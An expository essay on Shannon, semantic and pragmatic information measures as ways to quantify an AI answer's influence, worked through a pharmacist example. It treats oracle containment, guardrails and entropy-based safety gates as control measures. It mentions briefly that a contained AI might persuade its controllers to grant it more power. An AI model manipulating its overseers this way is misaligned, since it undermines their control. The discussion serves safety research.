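# Shannon, semantic and pragmatic information as measures of an AI answer's influence

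## What does it mean to measure the information in an answer?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. The design appeals to people who worry about powerful AI because a system with no bank account or network connection can achieve things only through its readers. But *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly contained AI affects the world through its answers, and that a sufficiently skilled one might talk its controllers into giving it more power. Answers can also affect the world without any trickery, since, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes, they inform the decisions of users, who do act in the world. A prediction can even come true because people heard it, and *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019)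 gives this as a reason to think that the influence of question-answering systems is less limited than it first appears.

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small simulation of such a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their oracle predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, and investors and customers reacted to its predictions. Once a prediction was public, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned without one, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course for a profit of 6, with a public prediction of 6, earned 7.8. A public prediction of 20 would have raised its profit to 16.2.

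If an AI's answers are its only channel of influence, one obvious safeguard is to limit how much information it gives out. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a design of this kind, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short, fixed list of answers. Such a limit seems easy to state and check because information has a standard unit, the bit. But the company example gives some reason to doubt that limiting information limits influence. If every figure on a list is equally likely, selecting "20" takes exactly as many bits as selecting "6", yet it changes the profit much more.

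At least one current proposal limits an answer's predicted effect on the odds of harm, regardless of the answer's length. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI trained only to estimate how probable statements are, with a guardrail between it and the user. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than abstaining, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) by more than a set threshold. Whether a limit in bits could serve the same purpose depends on what a bit measures.

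### Messages and the set they come from

The bit comes from telephone and telegraph engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) described the basic problem as reproducing at one place a message chosen at another. He granted that messages often have meaning but considered it irrelevant to the engineer. He focused instead on the fact that the actual message is one "selected from a set of possible messages". The designer of a telegraph line doesn't know which messages customers will send, so the line has to work for all of them.

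Shannon's quantities have values only for a message ensemble, which is a set of possible messages together with their probabilities. His paper gives the example of telegraph companies, which sold standardized greeting and anniversary telegrams and transmitted a sentence or two of good wishes as a short sequence of numbers. Suppose that the catalogue holds 32 greetings, all equally popular. Five binary digits are then enough to identify any one of them, because 2⁵ = 32. On a teletype with 32 equally likely symbols, a single symbol also takes five bits, so a whole sentence of birthday wishes can take as many bits as one letter. Sending the same sentence symbol by symbol, at a length of sixty symbols, would take 300 bits, although the recipient would read the same words.

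The mathematician Warren Weaver wrote in his introduction to Shannon's theory that information in this sense has less to do with the message a person sends than with the messages they could have sent.

### Surprisal and entropy

Surprisal is the Shannon information of one message. For a message x with probability p(x) it is

h(x) = log₂ (1/p(x)) = −log₂ p(x) bits.

The tutorial *Information Theory* (2018) introduces the formula with a coin. Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2 and a surprisal of 1 bit. Any one face of a fair die has probability 1/6 and a surprisal of about 2.58 bits. A certain event has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits.

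Because surprisal is logarithmic, the surprisals of independent events add. Two particular faces on two dice have a probability of 1/36 and a surprisal of 5.17 bits, twice that of one die. Shannon justified the logarithm partly by intuition, since people feel that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. Surprisal expresses the probability of a message on another scale. It doesn't measure a person's reaction, and someone may be bored by a message of 20 bits or shaken by one of 2.

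Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that a source could send:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The entropy is 1 bit for the fair coin and 2.58 bits for the fair die. For the bent coin it is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits, because the surprising result rarely comes up. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. With n possible outcomes, its maximum is log₂ n bits, when all outcomes are equally likely.

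That maximum makes a short list of answers attractive as a safeguard. An AI that must choose between two answers cannot produce more than one bit per answer on average, whatever the answers and their probabilities. This limit applies only to the average, so a single answer can exceed it. Tails on the bent coin has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, even though the coin has only two sides.

Why this formula and no other? Shannon asked for a measure of uncertainty with three properties. It should vary continuously with the probabilities, and among equally likely outcomes it should grow with their number. It should also not depend on whether a choice happens in one step or in two. A die shows how that last condition works. Suppose that someone will report a throw as "even", "one or three", or "five", with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The reporter could give the result at once. Or the reporter could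 first announce whether the throw is odd or even and then, in the half of cases where it is odd, add which odd result it was. The totals must agree:

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3) = 1 + 0.46 = 1.46 bits.

Shannon proved that only the formula above, up to a choice of unit, has all three properties. He gave the proof little weight, and wrote that the real justification of his definitions lay in their implications. The most important implication is that about NH binary digits are enough to specify a long run of N symbols from a source, because the run will almost certainly belong to a group of roughly 2^(NH) typical sequences. For example, a record of 1,000 throws of the bent coin compresses to about 470 binary digits. This result is very useful for storage and transmission, but it doesn't take into account a reader or anything a reader might do.

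### Mutual information

Entropy also leaves out what the message is about. A second variable brings the subject matter in. Let X be the thing in question and Y the answer. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once the answer is known, and mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

For example, a listener who learns only whether a fair die came up odd or even goes from six possibilities to three, so their uncertainty falls from 2.58 bits to 1.58. The answer carries 1 bit of information about the throw.

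Answers are rarely that reliable. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin and reports it correctly nine times in ten. After either report, the listener gives probability 0.9 to the side the friend named. This reduces the listener's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The report's entropy is still 1 bit, because the friend says "heads" half the time. If the friend guesses at random without looking, the entropy stays at 1 bit but the mutual information falls to zero. An answer's entropy is therefore an upper limit on the information it carries about its subject, and the actual amount can be anywhere from zero to that limit.

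Shannon showed that, on average, knowing one variable never increases the uncertainty about another, but a single message can increase it. For example, the same friend might report on the bent coin and call "tails" when the listener had given heads a probability of 0.9. That call can arise in two equally probable ways: the coin landed heads and the friend erred (0.9 × 0.1), or the coin landed tails and the friend was right (0.1 × 0.9). The listener should now give each side a probability of 1/2. Her uncertainty has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, even though she has learned something.

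### KL divergence

Cases like that need a quantity that registers how far a distribution has moved, whether or not it has become more certain. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution r from a distribution s is

D(r‖s) = Σ r(x) log₂ (r(x)/s(x)).

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the divergence as mean excess surprise, the extra surprisal an observer has on average when he believes that samples come from s but they come from r. An observer who expects the bent coin but watches a fair one sees tails half the time, with a surprisal of 3.32 bits each time. His surprisal averages 1.74 bits per throw, compared with 1 bit for an observer who expects a fair coin. The divergence is the difference, 0.74 bits.

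The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It isn't a distance, because it depends on the order of the distributions. An observer who expects a fair coin and watches the bent one averages 1 bit of surprisal per throw, 0.53 more than the 0.47 he would average if he knew the coin's bias. Swapping the distributions can change the divergence greatly. If someone is certain that a coin has two heads and watches a fair one, he will eventually see tails, to which he gave probability zero, so the divergence is infinite. If he expects a fair coin and watches a two-headed one, the divergence is 1 bit.

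If s is a person's beliefs before a message and r is her beliefs afterwards, KL divergence measures how much the message changed them. When the friend said "tails", the listener's probability went from 0.9 to 1/2, a change of 0.74 bits, even though she became more uncertain.

Mutual information turns out to be the average of such moves over the messages that might have come:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(y) D(p(X|y)‖p(X)).

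With the fair coin, either report shifts the listener from 1/2 to 0.9, which is 0.53 bits, the same figure as before. With the bent coin, the two reports move her by different amounts. The friend calls "heads" 82% of the time, which moves her by about 0.10 bits, and "tails" 18% of the time, which moves her by 0.74 bits. The mutual information, 0.21 bits, is the weighted average of the two, so it doesn't show how much they differ.

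Weinberger (2026) points out in *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information* that the equality holds only when the receiver's beliefs before the message equal the average of the beliefs that each possible message would produce, weighted by the probability of that message. This condition is easy to overlook. A receiver whose starting beliefs are wrong does not satisfy it, and Weinberger regards that as the more interesting case.

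### Surprise, meaning and effect

All of these formulas take probability distributions as inputs, and the user chooses which distributions to put in. The ways of measuring an answer differ more in that choice than in their mathematics. They fall into three families, which roughly follow Weaver's three levels of communication problem. Measures of surprise treat the answer as a selection from an ensemble and give its surprisal or the entropy of its source. Measures of meaning, or semantic information, quantify a sentence's content, for instance by how many possibilities it rules out. Measures of effect, or pragmatic information, quantify changes in the receiver's beliefs or decisions.

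The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) quotes Shannon's 1950 remark that a single concept of information would hardly account for all the applications of the field. Empirical research on AI's influence has met the same difficulty. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a user study, argues that recording whether a person accepted an AI's answer is too crude, and that researchers need both the direction and the size of the change in belief. Participants' beliefs shifted with how detailed an answer was and how confidently it was phrased, neither of which appears in a count of accepted answers.

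### A pharmacist and a one-word answer

We can compare all these measures on one case small enough to work out by hand. A pharmacist asks an AI whether a patient may take two drugs together, and the AI can answer only "safe" or "unsafe".

Before she hears the answer, she gives the pair a 1/16 chance of being unsafe and the AI a 1/15 chance of saying "unsafe". If it says "unsafe", her belief that the pair is unsafe rises to 15/16. If it says "safe", that belief drops to 0. Counting over 240 such questions shows that these numbers are consistent. She expects 15 of the pairs to be unsafe and 225 to be safe, and she expects the AI to catch all 15 unsafe pairs and raise one false alarm. It would then say "unsafe" 16 times, which is 1/15 of the questions, and be right in 15 of those 16 cases.

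She withholds the drugs with a probability equal to her belief that the pair is unsafe. A real pharmacist would more likely withhold every pair for which that belief exceeded some threshold. The matching rule is a simplification, and it makes her action vary as finely as her belief.

The example also assumes that the pharmacist decides without opening a reference book, which is a larger simplification than it may seem. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision maker who, like the pharmacist, uses Bayes's rule to update her beliefs on an AI's advice, but then chooses how much costly further information to gather. In that model, more informative advice can make the final decision worse, because it can shift her beliefs enough that she skips a valuable check, without being precise enough to replace that check.

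One number remains, and the pharmacist doesn't have it. The AI receives mostly hard cases, and in fact it answers "unsafe" half the time.

| | No answer yet | "safe" | "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief that the pair is unsafe | 1/16 | 0 | 15/16 |
| Probability that she withholds the drugs | 1/16 | 0 | 15/16 |
| Probability of the answer, as she expects it | – | 14/15 | 1/15 |
| Actual frequency of the answer | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |

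The word "unsafe" therefore belongs to two ensembles that have the same two messages but very different probabilities. Weinberger's condition holds for the pharmacist's expectations, since 1/15 of 15/16 is 1/16, but it fails for the AI's actual answer frequencies.

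## Which problems of communication did Shannon leave aside?

When Shannon called meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem", he meant that the designer of a telegraph line needs to know how often customers send each message, not what the messages mean. Leaving meaning out let him prove very general theorems. The best known concerns a source that produces H bits per second and a noisy channel that can carry C. If C is at least H, some code will deliver the messages with as few errors as anyone likes. If C is smaller, no code can bring the receiver's remaining uncertainty below H − C. This holds for speech, music and pictures alike, because the proof uses only probabilities and treats every wrong symbol as equally bad. To weigh errors by their consequences, Shannon would have had to know what each customer stood to lose, since a wrong digit might ruin a merchant in one telegram and pass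 unnoticed in another.

He partly allowed for such differences at the end of the paper, where he introduced a function for how undesirable it is to receive y when the sender transmitted x. He suggested that hearing experiments could in principle determine this function for speech. But his examples all concern how faithfully a signal is reproduced, not what the recipient does next.

### Weaver's three levels

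*The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) contains Weaver's essay *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), followed by a reprint of Shannon's paper. In the essay, Weaver defined communication as all the procedures by which one mind may affect another, including music and ballet. He sorted its problems into three levels, which also apply to the pharmacist and her one-word answer.

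| Level | Weaver's question, in paraphrase | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| A, technical | How accurately do the symbols arrive? | Does her screen show the word that the AI selected? |
| B, semantic | How closely does the receiver's interpretation match the sender's meaning? | Does she take "unsafe" to mean "at this patient's dose", as the designers intended, or "at any dose"? |
| C, effectiveness | How well does the meaning she receives lead to the desired conduct? | Does she withhold the drugs? |

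Weaver thought that more talk could never completely settle the level B problem of whether one person has understood another. A person who answers "Certainly, I do" when asked whether he understands may have misunderstood the question. Weaver illustrated this with a question in Polish and an answer in Japanese. Level C concerns the effect of a message on conduct, and he included everything in it from the mechanics of style to the psychology of propaganda. He argued that, if conduct is defined broadly enough, communication either affects conduct or has no discernible effect.

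Level C is a poor fit for a limit on an AI's influence because it asks only whether conduct changes in the "desired" way. Suppose the designers want the AI to reassure the pharmacist, but its answer alarms her into withholding a harmless pair of drugs. The answer fails at level C, but a limit on influence would still have to count the change in her conduct. In *A Theory of Pragmatic Information and Its Application to the Quasi-species Model*, Weinberger restates level C as a question about changing conduct and leaves out "desired".

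Weaver used a more suggestive word in his 1949 article for Scientific American, which *The Mathematics of Communication* reprints. The article lists the levels as technical, semantic and "influential", but it keeps the same definition, which refers to desired conduct. It omits the essay's remark that "success" and "desired" have no useful meaning without value judgments. It is also more cautious about the reach of Shannon's theory. In the essay, Weaver wrote that Shannon's account of the technical level goes a good way towards explaining the other two, whereas in the article he claimed only that the levels overlap more than one might suspect and that the theory is helpful and suggestive for the upper two.

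### Which technical limits carry upward

Weaver's firmest claim, made in both places, is that the accuracy of transmission limits how well a message can convey meaning and produce an effect. Any limit at level A would then also apply to levels B and C.

This is plainly right for some limits. Suppose the pharmacist asks which of eight equally likely doses suits a patient, and an AI that has the correct answer can reply with only one of two words. Identifying the dose takes 3 bits and the reply carries at most 1, so on average at least 2 bits of her uncertainty remain. Whatever code she and the designers agree on, she will pick the right dose at most one time in four, because the AI's knowledge reaches her only through that one word. Weinberger proved a similar limit for his own measure of effect, whose average over the possible messages cannot exceed their entropy. His proof assumes that the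 receiver's expectations match how often each message comes, which isn't true of the pharmacist.

The number of bits needed to signal a message does not limit the size of its effect. Weaver imagined a sender who chooses between two messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". An open or closed circuit is enough to signal the choice, so one bit can stand for the whole Bible if the recipient already has a copy. Its effect on the recipient then depends on the book and the reader. Similarly, the word "unsafe" takes the same signal whether the danger is a rash or death.

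Poor accuracy doesn't reliably reduce influence either. Suppose a fault replaces every answer with the result of a coin toss before it reaches the pharmacist, and she doesn't know. The capacity of the channel from the AI to her is now zero. She still withholds the drugs with probability 15/16 whenever her screen shows "unsafe", which happens half the time. On average she withholds about 47% of the pairs, compared with about 6% if she had no answers. The rate is also 47% when the channel works, because the AI itself answers "unsafe" half the time, so the fault only changes which patients go without their drugs.

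Channel capacity therefore limits how well a sender can fit the receiver's actions to the facts or to the sender's own plans, but not how far those actions move from the baseline. Such a limit is useful against an AI that pursues a detailed plan through its answers, but it isn't enough to contain the consequences of those answers, intended or not.

Weaver expected Shannon's diagram of a communication system to need only minor additions to cover meaning and effect. One was a "semantic receiver", which would decode each message a second time to suit its audience. Another was "semantic noise", the distortions of meaning that a speaker doesn't intend. By analogy with channels, he also proposed that an audience has a capacity, and that overloading it probably causes general confusion instead of just wasting the surplus. But Shannon's result about overloaded channels depends on known probabilities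 for the channel's errors, and Weaver gave no method for finding such probabilities for an audience.

### Why the third level waited

Roughly fifty years later, Weinberger looked for earlier work on information that changes conduct and found about one relevant reference, a 1991 paper by Atmanspacher and Scheingraber. He thought other researchers had confused level B with level C and had searched for an "amount of meaning" in the complexity of data. He missed work by at least two people who had tried to fill the gap in the 1950s, but level C did attract far less attention than level A.

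Measuring a message's effect requires a model of the receiver. The destination in Shannon's diagram is the person or thing the message is for, and his theorems require no further facts about it. To determine how the answer "unsafe" affected a pharmacist, a researcher has to know what she believed beforehand, which actions were open to her and what she would have done with no answer. The same answer has no effect on a colleague who had already decided to withhold the drugs.

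Conduct also has no agreed unit. An engineer can count wrong symbols on any line and compare the totals, but a researcher could measure the pharmacist's conduct by the number of decisions that changed, the money involved or the harm to patients, and each choice may rank the same answers differently. Engineers who design a network for one task can settle on a measure for that task, but it won't necessarily work for another.

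Donald MacKay, an information theorist and "brain physicist", studied communication from the receiver's side. *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (MacKay, 1969) collects his papers from the previous two decades, most of which concern how brains use information and how people exchange it. He took the meaning of a message to be the change it makes to the recipient's readiness to act in various circumstances, whether or not any action follows. On this view, "unsafe" affects the pharmacist by preparing her to refuse the drugs, even if the patient never comes back for them. *Publications* (2013), a reading list in the philosophy of information, says that MacKay's pragmatic approach deserved much closer scrutiny.

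*Towards a Behavioral Theory of Communication* (Ackoff, 1958) came closer to a formula. It describes a decision maker by her objectives and how much she values each, her possible courses of action, how efficiently each action serves each objective, and her probability of choosing it. A message informs her if it changes her choice probabilities, instructs her if it changes the efficiencies, and motivates her if it changes the values. Ackoff measured each effect as the amount in her state after the message minus the amount before it. This difference can be zero even when the message reverses her decision. When the pharmacist reads "unsafe", her probability of withholding goes from 1/16 to 15/16. If the amount of information in a state depends only on how unequal the choice probabilities are, it is the same before and after, so the difference is zero. KL divergence avoids this problem because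 it compares the probabilities of each action before and after the message.

### The functional account

Some philosophers think that information has been separated too sharply from meaning. MacKay later recalled that by 1955 it had become an accepted saying that information theory has nothing to do with meaning, and that he wanted to question this "hardening dogma". Mann, in *Consequences of a functional account of information*, calls this view the irrelevance claim and argues that it is false.

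Mann's argument starts within Shannon's own system. An encoded signal usually has two meanings, one nested in the other. When a telegraph clerk receives the number 17, it stands for entry 17 in the catalogue of greetings, and that entry expresses good wishes for a birthday. From the number, the clerk learns both which greeting the customer chose and which greeting to write out. Philosophers call content that is equally a report and an instruction "primitive content". Mann argues that Shannon's formulas measure exactly this content, because a rate of transmission can't be defined unless the signal stands for its source message.

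Mann accepts that the measure does not capture the birthday wishes themselves, since the transmission rate would be the same if the source message were a string of meaningless symbols. He thus agrees with most of what Weaver said, including that a meaningful message and a nonsensical one can contain equal information. Weaver also warned against the inference that Mann attacks, writing that engineering may still be relevant to meaning even if meaning is irrelevant to engineering. Mann's disagreement is with later writers who turned a working assumption of telephone engineers into a general law.

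Mann makes a stronger claim about signals outside telegraphy, which often stand directly for conditions in the world. On his functional account, information is relative to a user whose success depends on some condition. If a rat has learned that a bell precedes food, the information in the bell depends on how much more probable food has become, given what the rat has learned. The quantity describes something about what the bell means to the rat. Isaac (2018) makes a related proposal, in which a list of logarithms of probability ratios represents a signal's whole content. Unlike a single total, the list shows which possibilities became more probable. When the pharmacist reads "unsafe", the probability that the pair is unsafe rises by a factor of 15 and the probability that it is safe falls by the same factor, so the list is +3.91 and −3.91 bits.

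Neither proposal is enough to predict what a receiver will do. According to a test that Mann takes from the philosopher David Lewis, a signal is more of a report when the receiver may deliberate about what to do. Unlike a telegraph clerk, a pharmacist deliberates, so her action also depends on how bad she thinks a mistake would be, however precisely a formula measures the report she receives.

Mann introduces such costs through rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that calculates how little information a receiver needs if it tolerates a given cost of error. He describes two attempts to apply it to living things. Iglesias modelled the single cells of a slime mould, which follow chemical gradients towards one another when food is scarce. In his model, the cost rises as a cell's direction strays further from the right one, but Mann notes that it isn't clear how steeply it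 should rise. Sims analysed an experiment in which people saw two lines in turn and picked the longer. Their accuracy depended both on how bad they felt each error to be and on which lengths they expected, and the experimenter had to infer both from the same answers. Mann thinks researchers can do this with reasonable hypotheses and enough data. Anyone studying a real pharmacist would face the same difficulty. If she withheld two drugs, she might think the pair is probably unsafe, or she might think it is probably safe but dread being wrong.

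## Does a single AI answer have a definite number of bits?

There are at least three correct ways to count the bits in the answer the pharmacist received, "unsafe". A programmer would count 48, because the word has six characters and computers often use 8 bits for each (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*). An engineer with a log of the AI's answers would count 1 bit, because half of the logged answers are "unsafe". The pharmacist expected the word only once in 15 questions, so for her its surprisal is log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits.

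The three counts differ because they assume different probabilities. Even the programmer's count assumes them, though it doesn't seem to. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that every efficient code corresponds to a probability distribution, in which a code word of length l has probability 2^(−l). Using 48 bits for every six-character string is efficient only if all 2⁴⁸ such strings are equally likely, so that "unsafe" is no more probable than "qx7#pz".

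| Probabilities used | "unsafe" | "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| All strings of the same length equally likely (programmer) | 48 bits | 32 bits |
| The AI's actual frequencies (engineer) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The pharmacist's expectations | 3.91 bits | 0.10 bits |

The difference matters for a low-bandwidth oracle. The average information in a choice between two answers is guaranteed to be at most 1 bit only if the surprisals and the average use the same probabilities. Half of the answers the pharmacist receives have a surprisal of 3.91 bits for her and the other half have 0.10 bits, so the average is 2 bits per answer even though only two answers are possible. The extra bit is the KL divergence of the AI's actual frequencies from her expectations. After a few dozen answers she would presumably revise those expectations, and her count would fall towards the engineer's.

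### How a language model assigns a probability to an answer

The engineer had to estimate probabilities from a log, but a language model computes them as it writes. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put a typical token at three or four characters. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the tokens so far, and a sampling program picks one. The probability of a whole answer s to a prompt x is the product of these probabilities:

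P(s|x) = P(s₁|x) × P(s₂|s₁, x) × P(s₃|s₁, s₂, x) × …

The surprisals of the tokens therefore add up to the surprisal of the answer. Suppose that, for one pair of drugs, a model assigns probability 0.8 to the token "un", 0.99 to "safe" after it, and 0.95 to stopping there. The answer "unsafe" has a probability of 0.75 and a surprisal of 0.41 bits. This fourth count for the same word applies to one prompt, whereas the engineer's figure pooled the answers to all the pharmacist's questions.

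Every factor in the product depends on the prompt, so adding the patient's age or a request to be cautious can change the total. The total also depends on how the answer is worded, because all the ways of writing an answer share its probability, and a rare wording gets a small share. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. The language model GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

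*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the probability a listed answer loses in this way by subtracting the probability of the listed wording from the total probability of all its synonyms. If the model in the pharmacy gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.75 and "not safe" 0.15, the two wordings have surprisals of 0.42 and 2.74 bits. The message they share has a probability of 0.9, so its surprisal is only 0.15 bits.

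Holtzman and colleagues corrected for wording by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is". The ratio measures how much more probable the question makes the answer. Scoring answers by this ratio raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33% to 58% on a set of school science questions. But on a test of choosing how a passage continues, it reached only 54%, while averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens reached 77%. Someone also has to write the lead-in, so the correction replaces one choice of distribution with another.

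The number of bits also depends on the answer's length. Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one, so "These two drugs are not safe to take together" will usually have far more bits than "unsafe". A common remedy is to average the bits over the tokens. Farquhar and colleagues do this but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

Finally, operators can change the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the answer depends on one token, with probability 0.8 for "safe" and 0.2 for "unsafe". The surprisal of "unsafe" is 2.3 bits at temperature 1, 4.1 bits at 0.5 and 20 bits at 0.1. The pharmacist would read the same word in each case, and she probably doesn't know the temperature.

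### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning the model may answer differently if asked again. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes another. The entropy of the model's output doesn't reliably identify such errors, because it is also high when the model can phrase the same answer in many ways.

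Their alternative, semantic entropy, is an entropy over meanings. A program samples several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments. A language model then compares the answers, and two of them go into the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" belong together if the question was about the capital of France. The program adds up the probabilities within each group c and computes

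SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x).

If the model's owner doesn't reveal token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace P(c|x).

Suppose an AI free to choose its words answers the pharmacist's question ten times. It replies "unsafe" four times, "not safe" three times, "avoid this combination" twice and "safe" once. The entropy over wordings is 1.85 bits. If the first three wordings mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits.

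Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, it ranked a random correct answer as more trustworthy than a random incorrect one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the version that ignores meaning. But the score depends on how answers are grouped. If "avoid this combination" counts as advice and not as a claim about safety, it forms its own group and the semantic entropy in the example rises to 1.16 bits. The researchers had the same problem when a model gave the launch date of a television service. Some samples gave only the year and others the full date, and the method wrongly treated the difference as a sign of confabulation.

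Researchers have since tried other ways of comparing answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which replaces separate groups with a weighted network of entailments between answers. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, represent answers as points in a space and group nearby points. They report competitive results and argue that people can inspect such groups more easily. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still calls the literature on language models largely heuristic. Answers chosen from a fixed list don't need to be grouped. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), which tests language models that process audio, computes the entropy of such answers directly over the listed choices. The same method would work for an AI that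 can say only "safe" or "unsafe".

Even with a fixed list, the entropy depends on how someone samples the model. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered a multiple-choice question with "D", which was wrong, at a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits. Because this entropy was high, the question was passed to a larger model, which answered it correctly. The paper attributes the difference between the two entropies to the small model being confident about each token but not about which answer was correct. That is hard to accept for a one-letter answer, because if "D" really had a probability above 0.999, all five samples would almost certainly have been "D". The two figures probably come from different sampling settings and so describe different distributions.

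### Answers with no entropy

At a temperature close to zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If it always answers "unsafe" for a particular pair of drugs, its ordinary entropy and semantic entropy for that prompt are both zero. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that people gain no information from being told an outcome they already knew would happen. But the pharmacist didn't know what the AI would say, so when she reads "unsafe", her belief that the pair is unsafe still rises from 1/16 to 15/16. Readers also learn from a printed handbook, even though its text never varies.

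Suppose the model would answer "unsafe" only half the time if she repeated the question, so that its semantic entropy is 1 bit. She asks once, sees "unsafe", and changes her mind as much as before, because she can't see the other answers the model might have given. Semantic entropy is a property of the model and the prompt, so it doesn't measure how much an answer changes its reader.

Semantic entropy could affect the pharmacist if someone acted on it. In 2025, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggested using it as a safety gate in clinical work, since a model is more likely to be wrong when its answers conflict. Such a gate would stop some unreliable answers before she read them. Farquhar and colleagues warn, however, that the method doesn't address errors a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception. A consistent false alarm would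 pass the gate and persuade her just as much as a correct warning.

An AI's influence can increase even as its output entropy falls. If the AI starts to answer "unsafe" for every pair of drugs, its output entropy drops from 1 bit per answer to zero. Until the pharmacist notices and stops trusting it, she withholds 94% of the pairs, compared with 47% when the AI gave each answer half the time. A limit on output entropy would permit this change, although it doubles the number of patients who go without their drugs.

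### The value of one message

Entropy and mutual information are averages, so neither gives a value for the single answer the pharmacist received. Surprisal does, but it measures only how unexpected the answer was. A meaningless error code that she considered equally unlikely would have the same surprisal, but she would learn nothing about the drugs from it.

Neuroscientists faced this problem when they asked how much one response of a nerve cell reveals about what an animal has seen. They looked for ways to divide mutual information into the contributions of single responses. One common measure, specific surprise, is the KL divergence between the probabilities after and before the response, a formula that reappears for beliefs under the name Bayesian surprise. DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, argued for the reduction in uncertainty instead,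 which researchers call specific information:

i(y) = H(X) − H(X|y).

For the pharmacist, X is whether the pair is unsafe and y is the AI's answer.

| Measure, in bits | "unsafe" | "safe" | Average, as she expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 3.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Specific surprise | 3.42 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Specific information | 0 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Specific surprise and specific information both average to the mutual information, but they rank the two answers in opposite orders. The specific information of "unsafe" is zero because the pharmacist is as uncertain at a probability of 15/16 as she was at 1/16. Ackoff's measure could be zero for the same reason.

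DeWeese and Meister preferred specific information because it adds up over successive messages. Suppose the pharmacist reads "unsafe" and then opens a handbook whose entry returns her belief to 1/16. The specific information is zero for each message and zero for the two together. The specific surprise is 3.42 bits for each message, which sums to 6.84 bits, but it is zero for the two together because her belief ends where it began. DeWeese and Meister considered this mismatch a serious flaw and proved that only specific information avoids it.

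The drawback of additivity is that specific information can be negative. In the bent coin example, the friend's unexpected call of "tails" raised the listener's uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so its specific information is −0.53 bits. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* describes a similar effect in nerve cells, where early evidence of a rare stimulus makes a related measure negative even though it makes the true stimulus more probable. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) uses specific surprise because it is the only one of these measures that can never be negative.

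For measuring influence, the choice depends on whether the intermediate steps matter. If the pharmacist turned a patient away before opening the handbook, a total of zero would leave out that effect.

Bezzi (2006), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, compared these two measures with two others on an imaginary rat that runs along a track. One of its brain cells fires at a variable rate in one place and is silent everywhere else. Three of the measures assigned the most information to that place. DeWeese and Meister's measure assigned it the least, because the cell's behaviour was less predictable there than elsewhere. Bezzi concluded that there is no unique definition and that the right measure depends on the question. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2020), in *A measure for intrinsic information*, proved that another measure is the only one with three properties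 they wanted for a receiver who has no access to the channel or its source. Even with such a proof, people can still disagree about which properties to require.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought that probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he didn't see how to apply them to a novel. In the 1960s he, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed a measure that depends only on the text itself. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. A million zeros and the first million binary digits of π both have low complexity, because a short program can generate each of them. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are too few short programs to generate most such records. At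 most one string in 2^k can be shortened by k bits.

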